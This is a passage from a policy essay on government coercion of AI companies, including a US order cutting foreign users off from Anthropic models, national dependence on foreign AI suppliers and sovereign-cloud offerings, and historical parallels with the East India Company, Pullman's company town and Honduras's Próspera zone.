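According to Anthropic, officials were worried by reports that users could bypass the models' safety controls. The company replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other developers' models had them too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis.

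The order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It probably had little choice. A company can block connections from other countries, but it can't tell from an internet address whether a customer in Chicago is a foreigner. Unless Anthropic had already checked every user's nationality, it couldn't quickly exclude all foreigners without excluding Americans too.

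Media reports said the order came from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Just Security, this makes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely legal basis. Under this law, the Commerce Department can privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but they usually concern particular customers, and it had never used one so broadly.

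One way to challenge that basis is to argue that the risk is too remote. The law might cover a model that gives instructions for a biological weapon, but not a general worry that users could evade safety controls. Another is to argue that nobody exported anything, since a customer who uses Claude over the internet only sends questions and receives answers, while the model stays on the provider's computers. A court would need to see the order to judge either argument.

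Secrecy also made it hard to know what would end the order. Just Security urged the Commerce Department to explain what the threat was, what Anthropic had to fix, and whether other developers' models had the same problem. Anthropic remained competitive despite the episode, since a later model, Fable 5.2, was near the top of Epoch AI's index by November.

Governments seem to find it much easier to stop a company from supplying something than to force it to. Officials can check fairly easily whether a service is off. If they order a developer to build a military model without certain limits, they depend on its engineers to do the work properly, and may struggle to tell whether the engineers have done so. In that sense, the US government had nearly complete authority over Fable 5 in June, but much less over Claude in February.

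### When a refusal becomes a veto

Some of the Pentagon's defenders accept that a company can refuse to work with the government. One of them, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, also accepts that a company may criticise the government. He objects when a company becomes "embedded in military systems while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. People who like Anthropic's two limits might dislike the next company's. Commanders also need to know before a battle what their equipment will do.

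The military also denies that it wants machines to decide whom to kill. It says that humans make the final decisions when it uses AI against Iran, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have barely restricted the military at the time, which weakens both the case for punishing the company and the company's case for insisting on the limit.

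The opposing view is that a company must be able to refuse the state, and say why, without the state trying to destroy it. Lin's hearing gave this view some support. When she asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. The "all lawful uses" term also lets the executive's own lawyers judge first what is lawful, and the people under surveillance may never learn that they have something to challenge.

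These positions conflict less than they seem to. If the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, it can end the contract, so a supplier's refusal is not a veto. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Contracts could address Thayer's worry by requiring a supplier to give long notice, hand over what its replacement needs, and put any limits in writing before the military depends on the product.

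That answer fails if no other company can do the work. The electricity grid operator that no longer felt able to invite bids against Palantir would have been in trouble if Palantir had refused a use the operator needed. A state in that position needs some way to overrule its supplier. But it would be better for Congress to pass a law on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons than for a defence secretary and a chief executive to settle the question in a contract negotiation.

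### Other ways to force a company

A government's mildest instrument is its buying power. It can choose its suppliers and set its own terms, as Hegseth did in January when he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon AI contract. Normally a company that refuses loses only the government's business, and a large developer can survive without that. The Pentagon also has to use a worse model if it excludes the company with the best one.

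The Defense Production Act goes further, because it lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders for national defence. Hegseth threatened to use it but did not. It might have worked against Anthropic's usage policy, which was only contract language, but it would have been harder to use against limits built into the model. Lin found that Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. Whether the act can make a company create a product it has never sold is an open legal question, and engineers who objected could resign.

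The June order resembles export licensing, which a government can impose quickly. Breaking export controls is a crime, which helps to explain why Anthropic complied first and argued later. But export law governs foreigners' access, so a government that wanted to license every powerful model before Americans could use it would probably need a new statute. Heavy use of export controls would also push foreign customers towards open-weight models, the best of which trail the leading closed ones by only about four months.

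Nationalisation would give the government the most control but is the hardest to carry out. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A president who seized an AI company today would face the same objection. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Reports have put Anthropic's value at between about $1.3 trillion and almost $2 trillion, and even the lowest figure is nearly a fifth of annual federal spending.

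These limits are weakest during a war. The D.C. Circuit cited the conflict with Iran when it refused to suspend the designation, and again when it excused the Pentagon for giving Anthropic so little warning. A president would therefore face the least resistance from judges when he had the most reason, or the best excuse, to take control of an AI company.

### How coercion can strengthen the executive

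Each of these instruments limits a company's power by giving officials more. A developer that can refuse the government is another check on illegal or dangerous orders, much like an army officer who can refuse to carry them out. Losing that check is more serious for the uses in dispute, because mass surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers would help a ruler stay in power.

Competition protects customers from a supplier, but it also makes it easier for a government to get round a supplier's objections. Suppose six developers could do a job, and each has a 70% chance of refusing it. If they decide independently, the probability that all six refuse is 0.7^6, or about 12%, so the government will usually find a willing supplier. If punishing one company cuts each developer's chance of refusing from 70% to 40%, that probability drops to about 0.4%. In practice the decisions aren't independent,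 because once one company accepts a contract, its rivals have less to gain by holding out.

The executive can also do a lot before anyone stops it. Several agencies cut off Claude on the day of Trump's post. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic, but for four weeks contractors had to assume that he meant it, and many began looking for ways to stop using Claude. A smaller company might have given in or gone bankrupt before it reached a judge.

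Congress is supposed to oversee the use of these powers. Under § 3252, the defence secretary must tell several committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent them six identical notices that left out this explanation, and Congress did not ask for more. The June order was even harder for legislators to supervise because it was never made public.

An order that shuts the public out of a model but lets officials keep using it would be more dangerous. It would give a few people in government the exclusive access that Forethought lists among the risk factors for a coup, and it could begin with a real security problem. Congress could reduce the risk by making such orders expire after a few weeks unless a court renewed them, and by giving independent inspectors the same access to the model as the officials. Officials could still ask to keep some details secret,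 but they would have to justify the order to someone outside the executive.

The executive got only part of what it wanted in 2026. Lin, a trial judge, stopped the president's order to the agencies. Henderson, a Republican appointee, voted against the Pentagon, and Anthropic kept its two limits while raising a record sum from investors. But the D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713 stands for now, so a defence secretary can argue that any developer that trains limits into its models, as all the leading ones do, is a supply chain risk.

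## Countries that depend on foreign AI companies

When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, customers abroad lost access to two models, and their own courts and legislatures could do little about it. Most countries depend both on foreign AI companies, which can raise prices, change their terms or stop service, and on those companies' home governments, which can order the companies to stop service.

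A second AI supplier protects a country much less if it is under the same government as the first. Suppose that each year a given company has a 2% chance of cutting a country off, and the company's home government has a 3% chance of ordering all its companies to do so. A country with one American supplier then has a 4.9% chance of being without AI at some point in the year (1 − 0.98 × 0.97). With two American suppliers, the chance is still 3.0%, because one order from the US government would stop both. With two suppliers under different governments, it falls to about 0.2% (0.049²).

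These figures assume that the events are independent and that the country can move all its work to the remaining supplier at once. The NHS's experience with Palantir suggests that the second assumption is optimistic. The strongest alternatives to American models are Chinese, and many governments would worry about relying on those too.

### How a government can use a network against other countries

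*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why this kind of dependence tends to favour a few states. Newcomers to a network usually connect to whoever already has the most connections, so a few hubs carry most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, and governments with authority over them gain a source of power they didn't have to build.

The main financial example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank that wanted to trade internationally had little choice but to join.

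A government can exploit such a hub by collecting the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. A government can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States has done both with SWIFT. It used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 it pressed for Iranian banks to be disconnected. It needed European help to disconnect the banks because SWIFT is a Belgian company.

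AI services could strengthen both effects. A payment message reveals a sender, a recipient and a sum, but an official who asks an AI model for help may paste in a draft law or a negotiating position. The US government also needs no foreign help to cut off access to an American model.

Farrell and Newman add that a government with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. European privacy law, for example, limits what European governments can collect from internet companies. The June order suggests that the United States already has the institutions to cut off AI, though no court has tested the order's legal basis.

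Earlier scholars of globalisation, notably Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected dependence to be mutual and new hubs to appear over time, and this has partly happened. China accounted for 60% of the world's rare earth mining in 2024 and has a near-monopoly on processing, and its export controls on these minerals had an abrupt effect on the United States. The Netherlands has similar leverage through ASML's chipmaking machines. But a country that controls no hub has nothing comparable to withhold.

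### Where the computers are, and who runs them

In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the centres that other organisations use for AI work. About 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters that Epoch AI counted that year was in the United States and 15% was in China, although the count covered only a small part of the world's total.

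A country can host a data centre without controlling it. Under a 2024 partnership in the United Arab Emirates, the state-aligned company G42 owns the buildings and equipment, but Microsoft operates the service. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and a Brussels think tank, concludes that this leaves many decisions about security and compliance to an American company. Most such centres also use American-designed chips.

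How strong Europe looks in AI depends on the measure. Tanner and colleagues rank the EU as a leader in every layer of AI except computing hardware, apparently because they count a layer if any member state is strong in it. They also report that Europe imports over 80% of its digital technology, and uses about 20% of the world's microchips but makes only 9%. The import figure better indicates what would happen if a foreign supplier left.

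### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The first person he named was the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. US sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to sanctioned people. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

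Critics in Europe took this as proof that Washington could disable an institution in The Hague through its software supplier. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection.

Both versions can be true, because Khan lost his account while the court kept its service. Microsoft's wording does not make clear whether the company or the court disconnected him, but either way the cause was an American sanction. The episode is good evidence that the United States can reach an individual abroad through a supplier, but weaker evidence that it would cut off a whole country, because American companies would then lose an entire market and their customers elsewhere would be frightened.

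The court didn't wait to find out, and later that year chose to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. Microsoft had promised in April 2025 to legally challenge any order to suspend its European cloud services. That promise has some value, but Anthropic complied with the June order immediately, and even when a supplier does fight an order, its customers can be without the service for months.

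### What a "sovereign cloud" protects

Amazon, Microsoft and Google now sell European customers "sovereign" versions of their clouds. The products differ in detail, but customers usually buy them to guard against four risks.

| Worry | What a sovereign cloud can offer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaving the territory | Storage and processing inside the EU | Who can get at the data once it is there |
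| Foreign staff running the service | Local operators, or a local owner | The supplier still writes the software |
| Foreign legal orders | Encryption that hides stored data | US law can reach data that American companies hold abroad |
| Unwanted changes to the AI model | A fixed copy on the customer's own machines, if the supplier allows it | The copy ages, and newer versions come from the supplier |

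Data location is the easiest of these to guarantee and probably the least important. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) distinguishes data localisation, which requires data to stay in the country, from data sovereignty, which also requires control over the technology that stores and processes it. A foreign company can comply with a localisation rule and still manage the data.

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if the data is stored on a server in Frankfurt. Encryption helps if only the customer holds the keys, because the provider then has nothing readable to hand over. It helps less with AI because a model normally needs readable text to answer a question, so the text is exposed at least briefly on the machine that runs the model. Special chips can shield data during processing, but the customer then has to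 trust the chipmaker.

Updates are the hardest problem. Singh and Sengupta point out that a country can control a model when it adopts it and lose that control later, as retraining, user feedback and links to outside services change how the model behaves. A government can refuse updates, but its model then falls behind and may keep known security flaws. If it accepts them, it needs staff who can test each new version, as the NHS does.

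Open-weight models remove some of these dangers, because a ministry that has downloaded a model can keep it and run it on its own machines, without sending its questions to anyone else. Chinese open models had 818 million downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, compared with 601 million for American models and 141 million for European ones, according to Tanner and colleagues. However, downloads don't measure use, and proprietary systems still account for about 70% of model use.

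### Companies that sell sovereignty

Suppliers now sell products meant to address these worries. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) examines how Nvidia, the big cloud companies and several model developers advertise "sovereign" products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that "every country needs sovereign AI", and his company sells the chips to build it. Nvidia also markets "self-sovereign AI" to businesses, partly as a way to cope with government scrutiny. A French digital minister has called some American cloud offers "sovereignty-washing".

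A national project can deepen dependence on the company that supplies it. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. Its NeMo software for building models is open source, but organisations need a licence to use it in production, starting at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, a data centre with 100,000 licensed chips would pay $450 million a year. A customer that large would surely negotiate a discount, but its engineers would know Nvidia's tools best, and it would have a good reason to buy Nvidia's next chips.

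Yew and colleagues compare these arrangements with the concessions that let British and American oil companies operate in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Aramco, then an American company, described its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership in building the nation. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company answered disputes over profits with complicated royalty formulas, which helped turn a political argument about control into a technical one about calculation. Even after producing countries nationalised their oil, many still relied on foreign experts, because the companies had trained local workers to operate equipment but kept research and engineering elsewhere.

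The comparison has limits, some of which Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies came to extract a resource, while AI companies come to sell a product. Much of the evidence is also marketing material, which shows what companies promise more reliably than how dependent their customers become. In one respect, though, countries that buy AI may be worse off than the oil states were. Saudi Arabia still had its oil after it took over Aramco, but a government that seized a data centre would have chips that went out of date within a few years, and it would need a foreign supplier to replace them.

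Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a project transfers. For instance, a government could ask whether its engineers are learning skills they can use with any supplier's equipment, and whether they can modify a "sovereign" model without the vendor's tools.

### Three ways to depend less

Tanner and colleagues think it is infeasible for almost any country to build a full AI stack itself, from chips to applications. China has come closest, but even it has had trouble with advanced chips. There is no reliable estimate of what a full stack would cost. Proponents of EuroStack, a plan for European digital independence, have called for about €300 billion over ten years, which would pay only for shared infrastructure. That is €30 billion a year, and Anthropic alone was spending at a similar rate on computing and infrastructure by late 2026, so Europe would have to spend far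 more to match the leading companies. A full stack would protect a country against both foreign companies and their governments, but one missing layer would remove much of that protection.

Countries can also pool their money. If ten countries split the cost of EuroStack equally, each would pay €3 billion a year. In December 2025 France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands launched a consortium to develop open digital tools together. Singapore and Rwanda have led work on an AI guide for small states, which argues that such countries can gain more from coalitions than from isolation.

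Pooling replaces dependence on Washington with dependence on partners, which is probably safer for most European countries but still carries risk. Tanner and colleagues want the EU to concentrate its computing where energy is cheap instead of giving every member state a share. This would save money, but some governments would then pay for machines in a neighbouring country, and they would need to agree in advance who gets to use them first in an emergency.

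The third option is what Tanner and colleagues call "managed interdependence". A government goes through the layers of AI one at a time and asks:

- Would a disruption here hold up everything else?
- Could the government improve its position within three to five years?
- Are there other suppliers or designs?
- If it must depend on foreigners, can contracts, technical choices or a wider range of suppliers reduce the risk?

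For a medium-sized European country, advanced chips would score badly on the first three questions, so it might keep a reserve of chips and write long notice periods into its contracts. Applications for its hospitals and tax office would score much better. The country could build those at home and require common technical standards so that they run on more than one company's model.

This is the cheapest option to start because much of it is better planning and purchasing. It protects well against one company's bad behaviour but less well against a government that controls many suppliers, judging by the 3.0% figure above. Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would all prefer customers to manage their dependence rather than end it. Brookings says its donors don't influence its findings, and the case against a full stack is strong regardless of who funds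 Brookings.

### How open a country should be

Singh and Sengupta, who work for the consultancy Accenture, put the choice into a formula. Let openness, O, run from 0 (isolation) to 1 (full participation in global AI networks). Its benefits, g ln(1 + kO), grow more slowly as a country opens up, where g sets their size and k sets how quickly they tail off. The cost of exposure, pO, grows steadily. If α is the weight a government gives to sovereignty and λ is its sensitivity to risk, it should keep opening up until the next step costs as much as it brings in:

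(1 − α)gk / (1 + kO) = λp

Solving for O gives

O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Suppose α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4 and λ = 1. If p is 0.5, the best level of openness is 0.75. If a cut-off somewhere in the world then leads the government to expect twice as much harm from exposure, p rises to 1 and the best level falls to 0.25, though the benefits of openness haven't changed. On these numbers, one order like the one in June could drive away a lot of foreign business.

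The formula leaves out how much less a country would lose in a cut-off if it had a working fallback, because spending on domestic computing doesn't reduce p. Governments with some capacity of their own can probably safely be more open than the formula implies.

Singh and Sengupta also model how data and computing power support each other. A country's control over models gets a boost proportional to D × C, where D and C measure its data and computing capacity from 0 to 1. A country with plenty of data but little computing power (0.9 and 0.1) scores 0.09, while one with a moderate amount of each (0.5 and 0.5) scores 0.25. They use this to argue that India should plan its spending on the two together.

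### What governments are paying for

The amounts below come from Tanner and colleagues, except India's, which is from Singh and Sengupta.

| Programme | Money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | About €20 billion, public and private | Data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips to train frontier models |
| Brazil's AI plan | About 23 billion reais, to 2028 | National AI capacity, including supercomputers |
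| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.14 billion | Public computing and AI tools in Indian languages |
| UK Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | British AI for growth and national security |
| Singapore's SEA-LION | About $52 million | Models for Southeast Asian languages |

Singapore's SEA-LION is the cheapest programme and may be among the best value, because its aim is narrow. It reportedly handles Indonesian languages better than leading corporate models do. It doesn't reduce Singapore's need for foreign chips, but it wasn't expected to. Britain's fund has a much broader aim, but at up to £500 million it can't do much about the country's reliance on foreign chips, clouds and frontier models.

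Much of the EU's technology-sovereignty package was still at the proposal stage in February 2026. It included a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The European Commission also hoped to raise up to €200 billion for AI, including the gigafactories, mostly from outside its own budget. Tanner and colleagues found many of these plans promising but thought some might duplicate each other.

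Other governments mix national projects with foreign ones. In 2025, South Korea chose five teams to build sovereign models, and Amazon and the Korean company SK Group announced a $5.1 billion AI data centre in Ulsan.

### Whether the pursuit of sovereignty does harm

Frazier (2025) argues in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* that countries make everyone worse off when they seek complete control over their own data, computing, talent and energy. Once a government treats AI as a national security issue, it has a reason to steer development towards a few approved institutions with military links. Military projects then take money and researchers from health and education, and scientists share less across borders. Other governments see this and do the same, which helps to create the rivalry they all feared.

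He suggests that governments put part of their military AI budgets, perhaps 5%, into independent funds for civilian AI. More ambitiously, he wants agreements under which countries share AI technology by default and have to justify any restriction.

Frazier's argument fits the United States and China better than it fits most other countries. India and Singapore are paying mostly for AI that works in local languages, and few governments can afford the complete control he has in mind. Sovereignty programmes have also produced open models, such as the Emirates' Falcon, and the EU's plans rely increasingly on open-source software. This is some evidence against his fear that open research will decline.

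Frazier also criticised a US rule that limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration revoked the rule in May 2025, a month after he wrote. This might do little to reassure a government that depends on American chips, since a later administration could restore the limits just as quickly.

A more serious danger is that governments could misuse AI at home when no one abroad can switch it off. Tanner and colleagues warn that some governments could invoke sovereignty to justify surveillance and censorship. Microsoft was able to cut off the Israeli military unit that stored Palestinians' phone calls because the unit rented Microsoft's cloud. An army with its own cloud and models would have no outside supplier that could cut it off.

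Supporters of sovereign AI can answer that people have some say over their own government and none over a foreign company. This is a good answer in a country with fair elections and independent courts, but not for people whose government lacks both, or for those, like the Palestinians in Microsoft's case, who live under the surveillance of a state in which they cannot vote.

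## Companies that have ruled towns and territories

The English East India Company is the best-known company to have governed a territory. In the 1760s, anyone who owned £500 of its stock could vote at its meetings in London, but the people it taxed in Bengal could not. Critics of AI companies often bring the company up. Gautam Mukunda did so in a 2026 column for Bloomberg, after executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined heads of government at a G7 summit. The comparison is worth testing because we know how the company gained and lost its powers.

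### How a trading company came to tax Bengal

On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a 15-year monopoly on English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope. Their charter let them make rules for their employees but gave them no land or subjects. Later monarchs, above all Charles II, added the right to mint coins, hold courts, raise troops and make war on non-Christian rulers.

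An English king had no authority over Bengal, so the East India Company needed a grant from someone who did. It defeated Bengal's ruler in 1757 and an alliance that included the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, in 1764. The next year the emperor gave it the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces and run their civil courts, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year.

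For a long time the company maintained the appearance that somebody else ruled. Its Bengal rupees carried the emperor's name until 1835, and a local prince remained nominally responsible for criminal justice. Bremmer is right that such companies worked through governments that were still formally in charge, but the emperor could not have dismissed the company.

The East India Company used Bengal's taxes to pay for an army, which conquered more land to tax. Mukunda puts that army at about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. Most of the soldiers were Indian, and Mukunda notes that they swore loyalty to the company rather than the Crown.

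The rains failed in Bengal in 1769 and famine followed. Mukunda writes that the company raised taxes while people starved, and that at least one million people died, perhaps as many as ten million. The high figure fits a report by Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772 and thought at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Some later historians have argued that the toll was much nearer one million.

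Hastings also told the directors that the company had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, because its officials had kept the revenue up by force. If a third of the taxpayers die and the total stays the same, each survivor has to pay 50% more. The company didn't cause the drought, but a ruler who depended on Bengalis' goodwill would have had more reason to cut taxes. The company answered to shareholders thousands of miles away, and in 1771 it paid them a 12.5% dividend.

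### How Parliament took the power back

Parliament took 85 years to remove the company from government, in five main steps.

| Act | What prompted it | What changed | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | The company could not pay its debts and asked for a loan | Ministers could read its letters about revenue and war; Calcutta got a governor-general and a royal court | Its territory, its trade monopoly and most appointments |
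| 1784 | Costly wars, more debt and a divided council in Calcutta | A board of ministers could direct its government of India | Its trade and most appointments |
| 1813 | British merchants wanted to trade with India, and the charter was running out | Parliament opened most of the Indian trade and asserted the Crown's sovereignty | Tea, trade with China and the administration of India |
| 1833 | Merchants wanted the China trade too | The company stopped trading and held India in trust for the Crown | The administration, the army and a 10.5% dividend paid from Indian taxes |
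| 1858 | A rebellion that began among its own Indian soldiers in 1857 | The Crown took over its territory, army and administration | Its legal existence and its dividend, until 1874 |

Parliament responded more to the company's debts than to the famine, and ministers stepped in once the company needed £1.4 million from them. The Treasury had taken £400,000 a year from the company since 1767, so the British state had a financial interest in Bengal's taxes. By Mukunda's account, almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons in the 1770s held the company's stock or were paid by it, which gave it a more direct hold on a legislature than AI companies get from election spending.

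Distance weakened London's control over the East India Company. A letter from London could take six months to reach Calcutta, so a governor could start and finish a war before anyone at home objected. Although the 1784 act condemned schemes of conquest in India, the company conquered much of it over the next seventy years.

Expiry dates worked better. From 1793 the charter ran for 20 years at a time, so the company regularly had to persuade Parliament to renew it, and its competitors knew when to lobby. Parliament ended the Indian monopoly at one renewal and the China monopoly at the next. A government that buys AI could use fixed terms too, but only if it has an alternative when the term ends.

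Parliament showed that a state can take power back from a company, but none of the five acts gave Indians control over their government. When the Crown took over in 1858, it kept many of the company's officials and went on charging Indian taxpayers for the dividend. Famines killed millions more people under direct British rule.

### Why kings used companies, and why most of them failed

In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman call these bodies company-states because they were businesses that also held sovereign powers. Phillips and Sharman argue that European rulers in the seventeenth century wanted trade and influence in distant places but lacked the money and administrators to get them. Granting a charter cost a ruler very little, and merchants would pay for forts and soldiers if a monopoly gave them a good chance of earning the money back.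 Selling shares let the merchants spread the risk of voyages that might take two years.

Most company-states failed. The Dutch West India Company fought Spain and Portugal in the Atlantic, and its wars cost more than its trade could support. Independent traders undercut the Royal African Company, which held England's monopoly on the slave trade. By the nineteenth century European states were richer and better organised, and more people thought that governing and trading should be separate. When governments revived the model to colonise Africa cheaply, investors often did badly. The British South Africa Company administered what became Rhodesia for more than 30 years without paying its shareholders a dividend.

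This history is fairly hopeful for anyone worried about AI companies, because it suggests that states give companies the functions they can't perform themselves and take them back once they can. But the British state was gaining officials and tax revenue the whole time it was bringing the East India Company under control. An agency that rents its AI may be losing the staff it would need to take the work back.

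### Company towns

Some companies have also governed on a much smaller scale, inside states strong enough to stop them. George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, built a town for his workers outside Chicago in the 1880s. His company owned the houses, shops, library and church, and could end a tenant's lease with ten days' notice.

During the depression that began in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter but did not lower rents. Suppose a worker paid $15 a month in rent and his monthly wage fell from $50 to $37.50. He would have had $22.50 left after rent instead of $35, a drop of 36%. A worker who lived elsewhere could at least have bargained with a landlord who was not his employer.

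Pullman's workers went on strike in May 1894. Railway workers across much of the country then refused to handle trains that carried Pullman cars, and President Cleveland sent in troops to break the boycott. A federal commission later found that rents in the company's town were 20 to 25% higher than rents for similar homes nearby, leaving aside the town's better sanitation and appearance.

Illinois also sued the company. In 1898 the state's supreme court ruled that a charter to make railway cars gave the company no power to own and run a town. The court ordered it to sell the property it didn't need for its business. That remedy would not work against most companies now, because American states have since let corporations pursue any lawful business. A court couldn't stop an AI developer from running a payment system or a school just because its charter mentions only software.

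In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the US Supreme Court let a company keep its town but limited what it could do there. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature on a pavement in Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile. The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned the pavement and the rest of the town, and paid the deputy sheriff who arrested her. Alabama's courts convicted her of trespassing. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It reasoned that the more an owner opens property to the public, the more the public's constitutional rights limit what the owner may do. It also held that people in company towns, like other citizens, needed uncensored information to make decisions about their country.

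Courts have applied *Marsh* narrowly. The Supreme Court refused to extend it to shopping centres in 1976. In 2020 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to YouTube, because hosting other people's speech is not something that only governments have traditionally done. A user who relied on *Marsh* to challenge an AI company for closing their account would probably lose for the same reason.

### The case for private government

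Pullman's workers struck because they disliked how the company treated them, but many people also dislike how their elected governments treat them. The economist Charles Tiebout suggested in 1956 that local governments could compete for residents much as shops compete for customers. Each town offers a mix of taxes and services, and households move to the town they prefer. A town with high taxes and bad roads loses residents, even if voters keep its mayor in office.

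Moving also gives an individual more power than voting, because a family that moves changes the laws it lives under, while one vote among millions almost never changes the law. A private city can also put its residents' rights in a contract they can enforce, and few voters have such a contract with their government.

A company that owns the land it governs also has a financial reason to govern well. Suppose it owns 1,000 plots and a bad rule makes each worth $1,000 a year less to tenants. At a 5% interest rate, the company's land loses $20 million in value (1,000 × $1,000 ÷ 0.05). An elected mayor who makes the same mistake loses no money personally and may still be re-elected.

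Tiebout's result depends on strong assumptions. He explicitly assumed that people can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't depend on a local job, and that nothing a town does affects its neighbours. The result doesn't apply to Pullman's tenants, if only because they depended on local jobs. Where moving is expensive, residents are locked in much as a software supplier's customers are.

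Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people's ability to leave an organisation they dislike (exit) can weaken efforts to change it from within (voice). He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, leaving the railways with those who complained least, and public money covered the losses. A town might likewise get worse for those who stay if its most demanding residents can easily leave.

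Hirschman's point also applies to AI suppliers. If the hospitals with the best technical staff leave a national platform, those that remain will have fewer people who can argue with the supplier. Competition protects the customers who can leave, so a government that relies on it still has to give the others a way to complain and be heard.

### Próspera, a private city in Honduras

Próspera, a semi-autonomous zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known recent attempt to put these ideas into practice. It grew out of the idea of a charter city, a new city with different rules from the country around it. According to El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026), its promoters present it as a private government that can compete with state bureaucracies, while critics call it an enclave of corporate power with little democratic control. Its investors have ties to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir.

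Honduras's supreme court struck down a first charter-city law in 2012. That December, Congress dismissed four of the five judges on the court's constitutional bench. In 2013 it passed a revised law for Zones for Employment and Economic Development, which could have their own regulations, taxes and courts. The remade court upheld the new law in 2014.

Honduras certified the zone in December 2017. In its *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), Honduras Próspera Inc. says the state guaranteed the zone's rules for 50 years through several layers of protection. One of these was a stability agreement that the two sides signed in March 2021.

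Xiomara Castro won the presidency later that year after campaigning against the zones, and Congress repealed the law in April 2022. In September 2024 the supreme court ruled unanimously that the zones were unconstitutional and, by eight votes to seven, that the law had been void from the start, as El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras* reports. The company says Castro's government had "stacked" the court. That may be fair, but politicians had also remade the court that upheld the law in 2014.

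#### The claim against Honduras

By then the company had filed a claim, in December 2022, at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that hears cases between investors and states. It filed under a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. The company first asked for more than $10.7 billion and has since cut this to about $1.63 billion, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* (2026). The smaller sum is roughly $150 for every person in Honduras. An arbitration expert told the newspaper to expect an award in 2028.

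Honduras argued that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. The tribunal rejected this argument in ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025). The treaty that created ICSID drops that requirement unless a state says otherwise, and Honduras doesn't appear to have told the centre it wanted an exception. According to Proceso Digital's *Honduras pierde primera batalla ante CIADI por demanda de Honduras Prospera Inc*, the tribunal also thought a local case would have been futile because the Honduran supreme court would have upheld the repeal.

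The tribunal has not yet decided whether Honduras owes anything. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a constitutional lawyer interviewed in El Heraldo's *Zede en Honduras*, thinks the company has grounds to sue because it invested while the law was in force. But nobody has taken its property, and it will have to prove how much it lost.

#### A zone without a law

The zone's companies still operate, though without the legal regime that attracted them. Próspera's chief executive, Erick Brimen, says it had about 600 firms and 3,500 jobs at its peak. The zone's administrators also continue to act as a government. On 15 September 2026 they swore in a "civil prosecutor", whose duties include enforcing the zone's rules and forcibly collecting taxes, according to Infobae's *Próspera ZEDE juramenta nuevo fiscal civil en medio de la disputa jurídica* (2026).

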